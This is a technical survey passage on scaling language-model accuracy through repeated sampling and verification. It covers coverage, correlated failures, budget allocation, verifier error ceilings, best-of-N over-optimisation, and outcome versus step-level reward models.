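More samples cannot help where the solve rate is zero. None of the Pythia models solved any CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts, probably because they had seen little code in training. But a long run of failures doesn't show that success is impossible, as *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026) notes about its own large sampling runs. Llama-3-8B-Instruct almost never solves 44 of the 128 MATH problems, but after 10,000 attempts only two of the 128 remained unsolved (98.44% coverage).

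Solve rates stay low when a model keeps making the same mistake. Bay and Yearick analysed 256 answers from a small Llama model to each of 500 competition problems, and found only about 13 different answers to a typical problem. At least one answer was correct for 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was correct for only 45%. Each problem's solve rate barely changed across five separate sessions, so the draws behave as the formula assumes, with no draw influencing the next. Mistakes repeat because the model puts most of its probability on a few wrong answers.

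Coding agents also repeat themselves. *SWE-Trail* (2026) compares five independent attempts at each of a set of software issues. Each further attempt solves fewer new issues than the last and edits fewer files that earlier attempts had not touched. An agent that starts afresh has no record of what failed, so it may well return to the same part of the code.

Models tend to fail on the same problems, which limits the benefit of adding a second model. The solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on MATH have a correlation of 0.80, according to Iyengar, and 38 of the 128 problems have solve rates below 5% for both models. Mixing the two adds 1.6 percentage points to the success rate, compared with about five if their failures were independent. Giving some of one model's attempts to another helps only if the other does better on the problems that remain unsolved.

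Recent agents' failures overlap less, but still a great deal. *CWE-bench* (2026) gave each agent four attempts at each of 250 tasks in repairing insecure software. Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder and Gemini 4 Argon solved 198, 197 and 193 tasks respectively. Together they solved 226, which is 28 more than the best single agent, but with twelve attempts per task instead of four. If their failures had been independent, only two or three tasks would have remained unsolved, not 24. Even across 175 systems submitted to SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened set of 500 software issues, Iyengar counts 26 issues that none had resolved.

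### Coverage by guessing

High coverage may be weak evidence of a model's ability if the task has few possible answers. On a multiple-choice question with four options, ten random guesses include the right answer 94% of the time. Guessing can also work on mathematics problems, where the answers look more varied but many are small whole numbers.

Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025), in *Keep Guessing?*, measured how often guessing finds the correct answer on the same 128 MATH problems that Brown and colleagues used. Their baseline lists the most common answers in the benchmark's training set, without using the question. The top 1,000 answers include the correct one for 73% of the problems, compared with the 57% that Pythia-160M reached with 10,000 attempts. Yona and colleagues found that every Pythia model did worse than the list. They also read ten solutions in which Pythia-12B had reached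 the right answer, and the reasoning was wrong in nine.

Stronger models do better than guessing, but mostly in their first few samples. With 1,000 samples, Llama-3-70B-Instruct covers 97% of the problems. Ten samples from the model followed by 990 guesses from the list cover 91%. This comparison somewhat favours the list, because its entries are all different while the model's samples include repeats. Even so, the model's last 990 samples add only six percentage points over guessing, and they take about a hundred times as much compute as the first ten.

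The objection applies mainly to weak models and short answers. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct had reached the right answer to a GSM8K problem, and found the reasoning sound in more than 90% of them. The thousand most common programs or proofs are unlikely to include one that solves a new problem, so coverage on code and formal mathematics is better evidence of ability, as long as the tests are good.

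### Reasoning models and agents

Models that reason at length before answering still gain from more attempts, with the same diminishing returns. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, from October 2025, reports 16 runs of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. One run solved 27% of the problems. Each doubling of the number of runs then added 6.9, 5.9, 4.8 and 4.0 percentage points in turn, so 49% were solved in at least one of the 16 runs.

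Later models have solved problems that earlier ones never solved in any run, so a solve rate of zero for one model doesn't mean the problem will stay unsolved. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* (2026), ten runs of GPT-5.4 on the hardest tier solved 38% of the problems, including one that no model had solved before. All runs of all models up to then had together solved 42%, so pooling them added little to the ten runs of GPT-5.4.

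Current agents with similar single-attempt scores can differ in coverage because their solve rates are spread differently across tasks. On CWE-bench, the four leading agents are within three points of each other on a single attempt, but their coverage with four attempts ranges from 72.8% to 79.2%. GPT-6 Astra passes all four attempts on 138 tasks and has mixed results on only 44, so retries add little. Claude Opus 5.5 passes all four on 132 and has mixed results on 66. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is 6.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra on one attempt, yet slightly ahead with four. A more consistent model is better for someone limited to one attempt, but using a verifier to choose among its attempts improves its results less. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning can either widen or narrow coverage at large sample counts.

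On other tasks, the same model benefits substantially from a second attempt. *CUA-SWE* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on software projects with a visual interface. In the games category, the model solved 11 of 29 tasks (37.9%) on the first attempt, 17 (58.6%) within two attempts and 18 (62.1%) within three. The percentages are imprecise because there were so few tasks, but six of the seven additional tasks were solved on the second attempt.

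### Spreading a fixed budget over many problems

Many users have a set of problems and a limited number of attempts to divide among them. Meir and colleagues show that when difficulty varies, working on each problem until the verifier accepts an answer before moving on to the next wastes most of the attempts. The model eventually reaches a problem it almost never solves and uses up attempts there that would have solved many others.

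Their alternative, Reset-and-Discard (ReD), gives every problem one attempt, discards the problems whose answers the verifier accepts, and repeats with the rest. It works because a failure is evidence that a problem is hard. If solve rates are spread evenly between zero and one, the expected solve rate is 1/2 for an untried problem, 1/3 after one failure, and 1/12 after ten. The next attempt is therefore most likely to succeed on the problem with the fewest failures. Meir and colleagues prove that switching problems after every attempt is at least as good as switching after any larger number of attempts, whatever the distribution of difficulty. The result also holds with an imperfect verifier, provided that it is more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one.

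ReD's advantage is largest when the power-law exponent is below one, as it usually is for language models. The average number of attempts needed to solve a randomly chosen problem is then infinite, because the hardest problems dominate the average. If a solver finishes each problem before starting the next, the number solved grows only as the budget raised to that exponent. With the SWE-bench Lite exponent of 0.12, doubling the budget increases the number solved by about 9%. Under ReD, the number solved grows in proportion to the budget as long as there are new problems to try.

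Meir and colleagues tested this by replaying the attempts that Brown and colleagues had released for 266 SWE-bench Lite issues. When the agent finished each issue before moving on, it took 6,448 attempts to solve 10% of the issues and 16,165 to solve 25%. Under ReD, it took 182 attempts to solve 10% and 922 to solve 25%. Over the targets they tried, ReD needed 17 to 36 times fewer attempts. On GSM8K, with a budget of one attempt per problem, a small Llama model solved 81% of the problems under ReD and 34% when it worked through them in order.

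Much of that saving comes from comparing ReD with a poor alternative, since few people would let an agent try one issue hundreds of times while others wait. If an operator allows each issue up to five attempts and stops at the first success, the total cost and the number solved are the same on average as after five rounds of ReD. With ReD, though, nobody has to choose the limit of five in advance, and the budget can run out at any point without leaving easy problems untried. ReD doesn't raise the coverage that the model eventually reaches, and it doesn't help someone with a single hard problem, because they have no easier one to switch to.

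## How a verifier's mistakes limit the gain

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any candidate is right, but a user needs a single answer, and a real verifier sometimes picks a wrong one. Each further draw may produce a right answer, but it may also produce a wrong one that the verifier accepts.

### The success formula

Suppose a system draws N candidates for one problem, discards those the verifier rejects, and picks at random among the rest. The verifier accepts each candidate with probability s = tp + f(1 − p), so the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − (1 − s)^N. Whichever accepted candidate the system picks, the chance that it is correct is tp/s. The chance of ending with a correct answer is therefore

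(tp/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

Iyengar proves this by giving each candidate a random arrival time. Picking at random among the accepted candidates is then the same as taking the first to arrive, so the formula also covers a system that stops at its first acceptance. More draws leave the first factor, the precision ceiling, unchanged and raise only the second, which approaches one.

The answers a verifier accepts are least likely to be correct on hard problems, where repeated sampling is most needed. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.05, the ceiling is 67% on a problem with a solve rate of 0.1, as in the running example. On a problem with a solve rate of 0.01, the same verifier accepts 9 correct candidates and about 50 wrong ones out of every 1,000, so only 15% of accepted answers are correct. With a solve rate of 0.9, 99% are correct.

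The odds that an accepted answer is correct are the odds before checking, p/(1 − p), multiplied by t/f. Here t/f is 18, so the verifier improves the odds 18-fold on every problem. Starting odds of 1 to 9 become 2 to 1, but starting odds of 1 to 99 become only 2 to 11. For 90% of accepted answers to be correct at p = 0.01, f would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

False acceptances also end the search early. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) show in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* that drawing until the verifier accepts a candidate takes 1/s draws on average, where s is the probability that it accepts any given draw. At p = 0.01 that is 17 draws, while the first correct candidate takes 100 on average, so the system usually stops with a wrong answer before it finds a right one.

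In their analysis, the improvement over a single unchecked draw, tp/s − p, equals p(1 − p)(t − f)/s. Whether the verifier helps therefore depends on whether t − f, which statisticians call Youden's index, is positive. A verifier that accepts right and wrong answers equally often gives no improvement, however many candidates it checks, and one that accepts wrong answers more often gives worse results than a single unchecked draw.

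Mukherjee and colleagues then limit how far selection may shift the generator's distribution of answers, and compare a flawed verifier with ideal selection under the same limit. When the limit is tight, loosening it helps ideal selection more, so the flawed verifier's shortfall grows. When the limit is looser, a sufficiently accurate verifier can narrow the shortfall. Past a certain point, loosening the limit has no further effect, and a system that draws answers until the verifier accepts one has a shortfall of 1 − tp/s, the difference between perfect accuracy and the precision ceiling.

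So far, f has described a single problem. Over a set of problems, the ceiling is the average of the separate ceilings, so it depends on how the errors are spread. Suppose p is 0.1 on every problem and the average f is 0.05. If f is 0.05 on every problem, the ceiling is 67%. If f is zero on nine problems in ten and 0.5 on the tenth, the ceiling is 92%, because the errors lower the ceiling on only one problem in ten. Real tests can be more like the second case. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs for CodeContests problems against the example tests published with each problem, and found that f was zero for most problems but large for a few.

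### Unit tests that let bugs through

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) made the first detailed measurements of this limit in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python tasks with a few unit tests each, and the existing extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which have many more tests. They treated the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests as the ground truth, then drew at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

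The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. For several models, that share was large enough to put the precision ceiling below the single-attempt accuracy of GPT-4o, then a leading model, so no number of draws would let them catch up. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, and it was stronger when only those tasks were counted.

The bugs were ordinary. One task asks for the positive numbers in a list, and one solution converted decimals to whole numbers but still passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers. Other programs failed on an empty list or ran too slowly on long inputs. Incorrect programs that passed the tests also met the instructions about naming, comments and line length less often than correct ones.

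By the formula, a lower solve rate lowers the precision ceiling even if f stays the same. This is a simpler explanation than Stroebl and colleagues' speculation that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write fragile code. Iyengar found that f, the rate at which wrong programs pass, actually rose with the strength of the model on the original HumanEval tests, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is probably because a strong model's wrong programs fail only on unusual inputs, while a weak model's often fail on every input.

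The two findings are compatible because one concerns the share of passing programs that are wrong, and the other the share of wrong programs that pass. Suppose the weak model solves 10% of tasks and the strong one 85%, and that every correct program passes. A wrong program from the strong model can then be 20 times as likely to pass as one from the weak model, yet only 5% of the strong model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 12% of the weak model's, because the strong model writes far fewer wrong programs.

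Because f depends on the generator as well as the verifier, an operator who upgrades the generator has to measure f again. If the verifier gives scores, the operator can also reset the threshold for passing an answer, but a suite of pass-or-fail tests has no threshold to reset. Iyengar examined 19 reward models on MATH-500. With a fixed threshold, 16 of them passed wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model more often than wrong answers from an 8-billion-parameter one. After he reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 did, which is what chance would give.

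### Why the best number of attempts can be small

Under the success formula, extra draws never reduce the chance of a correct answer. They can still make the user worse off if a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, for example when a hidden bug reaches customers.

Stroebl and colleagues tested this by awarding one point for a correct program, deducting a penalty for a wrong program that passed, and giving zero if nothing passed within K attempts. They deducted nothing for compute. With a penalty of four points, the best K was five or less for all four Llama and Code Llama models they compared. When the penalty was high enough, the best K was zero, meaning the model was not worth using.

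An answer accepted on the tenth attempt is more likely to be wrong than one accepted on the first, because the easy tasks have already passed and those that remain are mostly hard ones, on which the verifier's acceptances are more often mistakes. On any given task, the tenth attempt is still as good as the first, since no draw depends on earlier ones.

A two-type model in the same paper illustrates this with values measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+. In the model, 58% of tasks are easy, with a solve rate of 0.87, and 42% are hard, with a solve rate of 0.13. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. On the first attempt, the system returns a correct program for 56% of tasks and a wrong one for 11%. The remaining third go on to a second attempt, and 83% of those are hard. The second attempt adds correct programs for 8.5% of all tasks and wrong ones for 6.1%.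 The third adds 2.8% and 3.9%, so it reduces the net benefit if a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good. If a wrong program does twice that much harm, even the second attempt isn't worth making.

The best K depends on the model as well as the penalty. For the Code Llama models, wrong programs became more common only gradually as attempts increased, and the best K was much higher at low penalties. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference. They used tests written by people and left open how far the results apply to model-written tests, which may reject correct programs as well as accept wrong ones.

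*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sorted mathematics problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic verifier passed one. Human experts then re-examined a random sample of the passing answers. They found that 28% were wrong for problems that needed two attempts, 35% for those that needed three or four, and 49% for those that needed five to eight. Two language models doing the same re-examination also found a rise, but one model's figures were about half the experts' and the other's about a quarter, so an operator who relied on either model would have greatly underestimated the verifier's errors.

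Rao and colleagues explain the rise with Bayes' rule. If a verifier passes one candidate in N, its acceptance rate on that problem is roughly 1/N. Correcting for the false-acceptance rate f gives an estimated solve rate of (1/N − f)/(1 − f), assuming that the verifier accepts every correct answer. With f = 0.05, the estimated chance that the passing answer is wrong is 5% when N is 2, 16% when N is 4 and 37% when N is 8. At N = 20, false acceptances alone are enough to explain the single pass, so the estimate reaches 100%. That figure is too extreme, because one pass in 20 is weak evidence about the true rate, but a pass does become less trustworthy as the number of failures before it grows, and counting them requires no extra sampling.

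### When the highest score belongs to a wrong answer

In best-of-N, where the system returns the top scorer, more draws can lower accuracy itself, even with no penalty for wrong answers.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a competition between the highest-scoring right candidate and the highest-scoring wrong one. The system succeeds if the right one scores higher. If each of N candidates is right with probability p, about Np are right and N(1 − p) are wrong. When N is small, the result depends mainly on which group scores higher on average, but when N is large, it depends on which group produces more extreme high scores.

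Suppose the scores in each group follow a normal distribution, with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c for correct answers, and μ_w and σ_w for wrong ones. The highest of N draws from a normal distribution lies roughly σ√(2 ln N) above the mean, so the group with the larger spread eventually wins, whatever the means. Accuracy therefore rises at first and then falls if

μ_c > μ_w and σ_w > σ_c.

Right answers score better on average here, but the scores of wrong answers vary more. The two maxima draw level at about

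N* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

The turnover is very sensitive to the spreads. If the means differ by 1 and σ_c is 1, the turnover occurs at about 7 candidates when σ_w is 1.5, about 260 when σ_w is 1.3, and about 270,000 when σ_w is 1.2. The formula is approximate and leaves out the solve rate. On hard problems, the samples include many more wrong answers than right ones, so the turnover occurs sooner.

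The other combinations of means and spreads give different curves. If right answers have both the higher mean score and the larger spread, accuracy keeps rising with N, though much more slowly than with a perfect verifier. On a single problem, a perfect verifier's failure rate falls exponentially with N, while this verifier's falls roughly as a power of N. If right answers have the lower mean but the larger spread, accuracy falls at first and recovers later. If they have the lower mean and the smaller spread, accuracy keeps falling.

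To see which case is common, Yano and colleagues used six leading reward models to score the 10,000 attempts per problem that Brown and colleagues had released. Right answers scored higher on average in 89% of problem–generator pairs. For most of the reward models, the scores of wrong answers were often more spread out than those of right answers, which is the condition for a rise followed by a fall.

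They also propose a way to stop sampling before accuracy starts to fall, without knowing which answers are right. After at least 32 draws, the method fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores, treats the one with the higher mean as the right answers, and stops once the number of draws passes the estimated point where accuracy starts to fall. With the reward model most prone to this decline, the method raised accuracy and saved samples on the datasets where accuracy would otherwise have declined. Elsewhere it did not improve accuracy. If wrong answers have the higher mean, the method mislabels the two groups and can stop too early.

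Iyengar derives a related limit that doesn't assume normal scores. As N grows, the accuracy of best-of-N approaches the share of answers at the very top of the score scale that are correct. This can be higher or lower than tp/s, the share of all accepted answers that are correct. On MATH-500, choosing by a score that Saad-Falcon and colleagues combined from many weak verifiers gives 86 to 93% accuracy, compared with about 81% when language-model judges accept or reject answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same score gives only 43%, below the 46 to 49% from a single judge call.

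### Over-optimisation of reward models

Researchers had seen the rise and fall earlier, in work on models trained to predict human preferences. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the cost of human labels by using one large "gold" reward model as the measure of true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons, used them to select answers, and tracked the gold score of those answers. The gold score rose and then fell, while the scores the smaller models gave kept rising.

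They measured the strength of selection by d, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For best-of-N the divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N. The gold score followed the curve

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. It peaks at d = α/(2β). The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and then used it to predict the results for up to 60,000. That is a smaller step than it sounds. Sixty times as many candidates raises d only from 2.4 to 3.2, which is why over-optimisation in best-of-N may take thousands of samples to appear. Larger reward models and more training data gave higher gold scores and less decline.

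Random error in the scores does not by itself explain a decline in true quality. Suppose the score equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. A high score then reflects both quality and noise, in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, true quality rises on average by half as much as the score. Selecting for higher scores therefore improves quality less than the scores suggest, but never lowers it on average. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise breaks these assumptions or something else causes the decline. The condition in Yano and colleagues' analysis is one way to break them, because scores vary more for wrong answers than for right ones.

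*Proof-Carrying Cognition* quantifies the milder case, in which noise only slows improvement. If the score and true quality are jointly normal with correlation ρ, best-of-N achieves a fraction ρ of the improvement that a perfect verifier would give from the same N candidates. Matching what a perfect verifier achieves with N candidates takes about N^(1/ρ²) candidates when N is very large. For ρ = 0.5 and N = 10, this formula gives 10,000, but it overestimates at ordinary values of N, and the exact calculation gives roughly 600.

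The same paper includes an experiment with short programs, whose true quality can be measured by running them. The researchers trained a simple scoring model on surface features of programs and compared its choices with those made by running the code. The programs chosen by running the code improved steadily as the number of candidates grew, and with 2,048 candidates they matched 83% of the required outputs. The scoring model's choices were best near 512 candidates, but at 2,048 they matched only 10%, barely above the 8% for a random program. In a second experiment, with about ten billion possible programs, the quality of the model's choices levelled off instead of falling. So a decline is possible but not inevitable, and it may depend on how many high-scoring bad candidates exist.

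A verifier can overrate wrong answers even when no one is trying to fool it. In tests with real language-model judges, prompting a model to write persuasive wrong answers did not raise the judges' scores, but searching through honestly written candidates turned up wrong answers that the judges rated far too highly.

The amount of data used to train a reward model also limits how much selection can achieve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, find that the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of human or model comparisons in the training data and K is the KL divergence. This is because, in their theoretical model, the quality of one response gives no information about the quality of another. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so selection can do no better than pick the best of those 2M.

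They tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it fitted closely for best-of-N and for a second way of shifting the generator towards high scores. Since K grows as ln N, extra candidates stop helping once K passes the logarithm of the amount of relevant data. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the data limit by only about 40%.

### When more judges help

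Taking the majority verdict of several unreliable judges works very well if they err independently. Three such judges, each with t = 0.9 and f = 0.05, have a majority verdict with t = 0.972 and f = 0.007, which raises the precision ceiling at p = 0.1 from 67% to 94%. If all three make the same mistakes, their majority verdict is no more accurate than a single judge's.

Sharing some mistakes can make a majority worse than a single judge. Write T_k and F_k for the true and false acceptance rates of a majority of k judges. The ceiling depends on them only through the ratio F_k/T_k, so Iyengar shows that k judges lower it exactly when

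F_k/F_1 > T_k/T_1.

The majority vote multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones because it turns the most common verdict on each candidate into a near certainty. In his example, 60% of wrong answers each have a 75% chance of persuading a judge, and the other 40% each have a 5% chance. A single judge accepts 47% of wrong answers, and a large panel accepts 60%. Nine in ten right answers convince every judge and the rest convince none, so a single judge and the panel both accept 90% of them. With p = 0.4, replacing the single judge with the panel lowers the ceiling from 56% to 50%.

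The ceiling can rise even when false acceptances increase, as long as true acceptances grow by a larger percentage. If a judge has a 60% chance of accepting each right answer, a large panel accepts all of them. True acceptances then grow by 67% and false ones by 28%, so the ceiling rises from 46% to 53%.

Both outcomes occur with real judges. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers are accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Going from one judge to a majority of nine calls raised the acceptance rate of wrong answers by 5.2% and that of right answers by 2.6%, both in relative terms. The ceiling fell on 61% of the problems, but the changes were small, so the eight extra calls had little effect on the share of problems solved, which moved by no more than 0.3 percentage points.

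On GPQA, nine calls cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised acceptance of right answers by 7%. The share of questions answered correctly rose by 1.2 percentage points with four candidates and by 4.8 with 64. Based on the judges' average error rates, the forecast gain with 64 candidates was 10 points. This was too high because the judges' accuracy varied with question difficulty, which an average over all questions doesn't show. The safest way to decide on a panel is to test it on a sample of the actual task with known answers.

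### Small budgets and large ones

False acceptances hardly matter when there are few draws, because the verifier has few chances to make one. Iyengar proves that they lower the success rate by at most N times the average f, relative to the same verifier with f = 0. The table illustrates this for t = 0.9 by comparing a verifier that never accepts a wrong answer with one that accepts 5% of them.

| Draws | p = 0.1, f = 0 | p = 0.1, f = 0.05 | p = 0.01, f = 0 | p = 0.01, f = 0.05 |
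|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0% | 9.0% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 31.4% | 29.3% | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 61.1% | 51.0% | 8.6% | 7.0% |
| 100 | 100.0% | 66.7% | 59.5% | 15.3% |
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 66.7% | 100.0% | 15.4% |

With four draws, the two verifiers perform almost equally well. With 1,000 draws, the flawed verifier loses a third of the achievable success on the easier problem and about 85% on the harder one.

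How strict the verifier should be therefore depends on the number of draws. A single draw succeeds with probability tp, so only the true acceptance rate t matters, whereas with unlimited draws only the ratio t/f matters. Suppose a stricter setting cuts t from 0.9 to 0.45 and f from 0.05 to 0.005. At p = 0.1, it halves the success rate of a single draw but raises the ceiling from 67% to 91%, and its success rate is higher than the lenient setting's from 25 draws onward.

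Iyengar found the same pattern with a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified. When the agent had one attempt per issue, filtering its work through a language-model verifier lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct fixes and the agent couldn't try again. It worked best to use no verifier for one attempt, a lenient one for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

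Small trials are also a poor guide to large runs. Iyengar simulated a flawed verifier on MATH and CodeContests and fitted a power law to the first 32 samples. The power law continued to predict growth, and it was off by an average of 7.6 percentage points at budgets of up to 8,192 samples. The success formula, with error rates estimated from the same 32 samples, was off by 1.9 points.

Those error rates have to be measured on answers already known to be right or wrong, and a perfect score on a small sample is weak evidence. If a verifier rejects all 100 wrong answers in a test, its false acceptance rate could still be as high as 3%. With t = 0.9, a 3% rate would cap precision at 23% on a problem the generator solves one time in a hundred.

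## Trained verifiers for whole answers and for single steps

Where there is no test suite or proof checker, developers can train a model to verify answers. It can score the whole answer or each step. Training it to score steps requires many more labels, and at first developers had to pay people to read solutions line by line to get them. But step scores can greatly reduce the number of attempts the generator needs.

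### Training on final answers

Cobbe and colleagues set the pattern for later work in 2021 with GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Freelancers and a data-labelling company, Surge AI, wrote the problems and their solutions. Other workers then solved every problem, and the researchers repaired or dropped those for which the answers did not match. In a final check on a smaller sample, workers still disagreed on 1.7% of the problems.

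Accuracy rose only slowly with model size. The team extrapolated that a model would need 10^16 parameters, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3, to solve 80% of the problems. But *TinyGSM* (2023) passed 80% with a model of 1.3 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on synthetic problems brought the model to 68.2%, and a trained verifier raised that to 81.5%.

Cobbe and colleagues first fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on the 7,500 training problems as the generator. They stopped after two passes through the data because further training made the model's attempts more alike, so fewer problems had a correct solution among 100 attempts. They then sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each by checking its final answer against the existing answer key, which gave about 750,000 labels with no further human work.

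The verifier was a second GPT-3 model with a small extra output for the probability that a solution is correct. The researchers trained it to estimate this probability after every token, even though every token in a solution has the same label. It learned more slowly at first than a verifier that gave a single estimate at the end, but the single-estimate verifier soon overfitted its training data and performed worse in the end.

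With 100 candidate solutions per problem, a 6-billion-parameter generator and verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. Cobbe and colleagues describe the gain as roughly equivalent to a 30-fold increase in model size. However, the small system had to generate and score all 100 solutions. If computation grows in proportion to parameters and tokens, that takes about seven times as much computation per question as one answer from the large model. The verifier gave no benefit when it was trained on only a small set of problems.

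Accuracy rose as the number of candidates increased to about 400 and then fell, an early case of the over-optimisation described in the previous section. The researchers got better results by letting the highest-scoring candidates vote on the final answer. The best number of voters was three to five with 100 candidates and about 30 with 3,200.

Cobbe and colleagues also varied the sizes of the generator and the verifier separately. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. They took this as a sign that the verifiers often relied on fairly coarse cues instead of checking the working thoroughly.

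### What a final answer leaves out

A model trained in this way is called an outcome reward model, and its labels have two weaknesses. The first is that a wrong derivation can end in the right answer, as with any answer key. For example, a solution that adds two and two where it should have multiplied them is labeled correct in the training data.

The other weakness is that a "wrong" label doesn't show where the solution went wrong. On a hard problem nearly every attempt fails, so one more failure gives the verifier little information. If the first error in a ten-step solution is at step seven, the verifier has to learn that the first six steps are sound by comparing many solutions.

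Some tasks, such as proving a theorem, have no final answer to compare. A proof is correct only if every step follows, and *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on final answers often accept proofs with obvious logical flaws.

A process reward model avoids these problems by scoring each step, but it can still make false acceptances and false rejections at the step level. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) calls a verifier "under-critical" when it passes a flawed solution and "over-critical" when it rejects a correct step.

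### 800,000 labels from people

OpenAI ran the first large test of step labels. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label each step of solutions that a version of GPT-4 had written to problems from the MATH benchmark. The labels were positive, negative and neutral. Neutral steps were valid but unhelpful or slightly misleading. The labellers stopped at the first negative step, which kept the work per solution low.

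The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 usable labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The team collected 1,085,590 labels in total and discarded those used for quality control or left incomplete. They don't report what the labeling cost. If each label took 30 seconds, an assumption for illustration, collecting all of them would have taken about 9,000 hours.

To get more from each label, the researchers mostly asked people to label solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current verifier. Apart from a few grading errors, each of these solutions had to contain a step that the verifier had misjudged. In a smaller simulation, one label chosen this way was as useful as about 2.6 labels chosen at random.

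The trained model reads a finished solution once and estimates, at the end of each step, the probability that the step is correct. Lightman and colleagues multiplied these probabilities to score the whole solution. This slightly penalises longer solutions, since ten steps at 0.95 give 0.60 and twenty give 0.36. Using the lowest step score instead avoids this penalty, but it made little difference in practice. It solved 77.6% of test problems, compared with 78.2% for multiplication.

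They compared three ways of choosing among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems:

| Method of choosing | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 69.6% |
| Outcome reward model | 72.4% |
| Process reward model | 78.2% |

The process model's lead grew with the number of candidates. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the outcome model got slightly worse with more candidates, while the process model did not.

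The two reward models had different training data, so the researchers ran a more controlled comparison with smaller models. They used the large process model in place of human labellers and had it label the same solutions either step by step or as a whole. A third set of labels came from the final answers. Small verifiers trained on step labels did best at every amount of data, because those labels show where the error is. Whole-solution labels from the large model came second. They beat final-answer labels, which also reward solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

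In all these tests, a solution counted as correct if its final answer was correct. The results therefore show that step labels help find right answers, but they don't measure how often the chosen solution has sound reasoning throughout.

An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues found that labeling whole answers and labeling single steps gave about the same accuracy on grade-school problems. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to the small number of step labels in that study. The short solutions may also matter, because a final answer is better evidence about the steps in a three-step solution than in a twenty-step one.

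Later datasets define a correct step differently. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult mathematics, counts any step that depends on an earlier error as wrong. The labelling guide of *VersaPRM* (2025) allows a good step to correct an earlier mistake and marks a step as bad if checking it would take extensive effort. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts read entire proofs because the first error is often trivial and the fatal one comes later. A verifier trained under one convention can therefore lose points under another without making a mathematical error.

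### Labels from unfinished solutions

Researchers soon found a way to label steps without people. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) judged each step by whether a model could reach the right answer from there. To label a step, they cut the solution off after it and had a second model, the completer, write eight different endings. A "hard" label counts the step as good if any ending reaches the known answer, and a "soft" label records the share that do.

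This replaces paid annotators with computing. Generating eight endings from each of the first nine steps of a ten-step solution produces 360 further steps, as much text as 36 complete solutions. The researchers labelled around 440,000 solutions this way. They report that the process takes a lot of computing but still costs much less than human annotation.

The labels are noisy because they measure the completer's success as well as the quality of the step. A completer may recover from a wrong step or reach the right answer by luck. If that happens one time in ten, a wrong step gets a good hard label 34% of the time with four endings and 57% of the time with eight. A sound step on a hard problem can also get a bad label. If the completer can finish the problem only one time in ten, there is a 43% chance that all eight endings fail.

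Wang and colleagues compared automatic labels with their own judgement of 160 steps from GSM8K solutions. Hard labels from four endings were right 86% of the time, and accuracy fell with more endings. Soft labels kept getting closer to the human labels as endings were added, as expected, since extra endings only make the measured share more precise. However, verifiers trained on the two kinds of label performed about equally well.

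The Math-Shepherd verifier, choosing among 256 candidates from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, picked a correct answer for 44.5% of MATH-500, the same 500 problems that Lightman and colleagues used. An outcome reward model did so for 40.4% and majority voting for 39.4%. On GSM8K, Math-Shepherd led the outcome model by only 1.4 points, which again suggests that step scores matter more when solutions are long.

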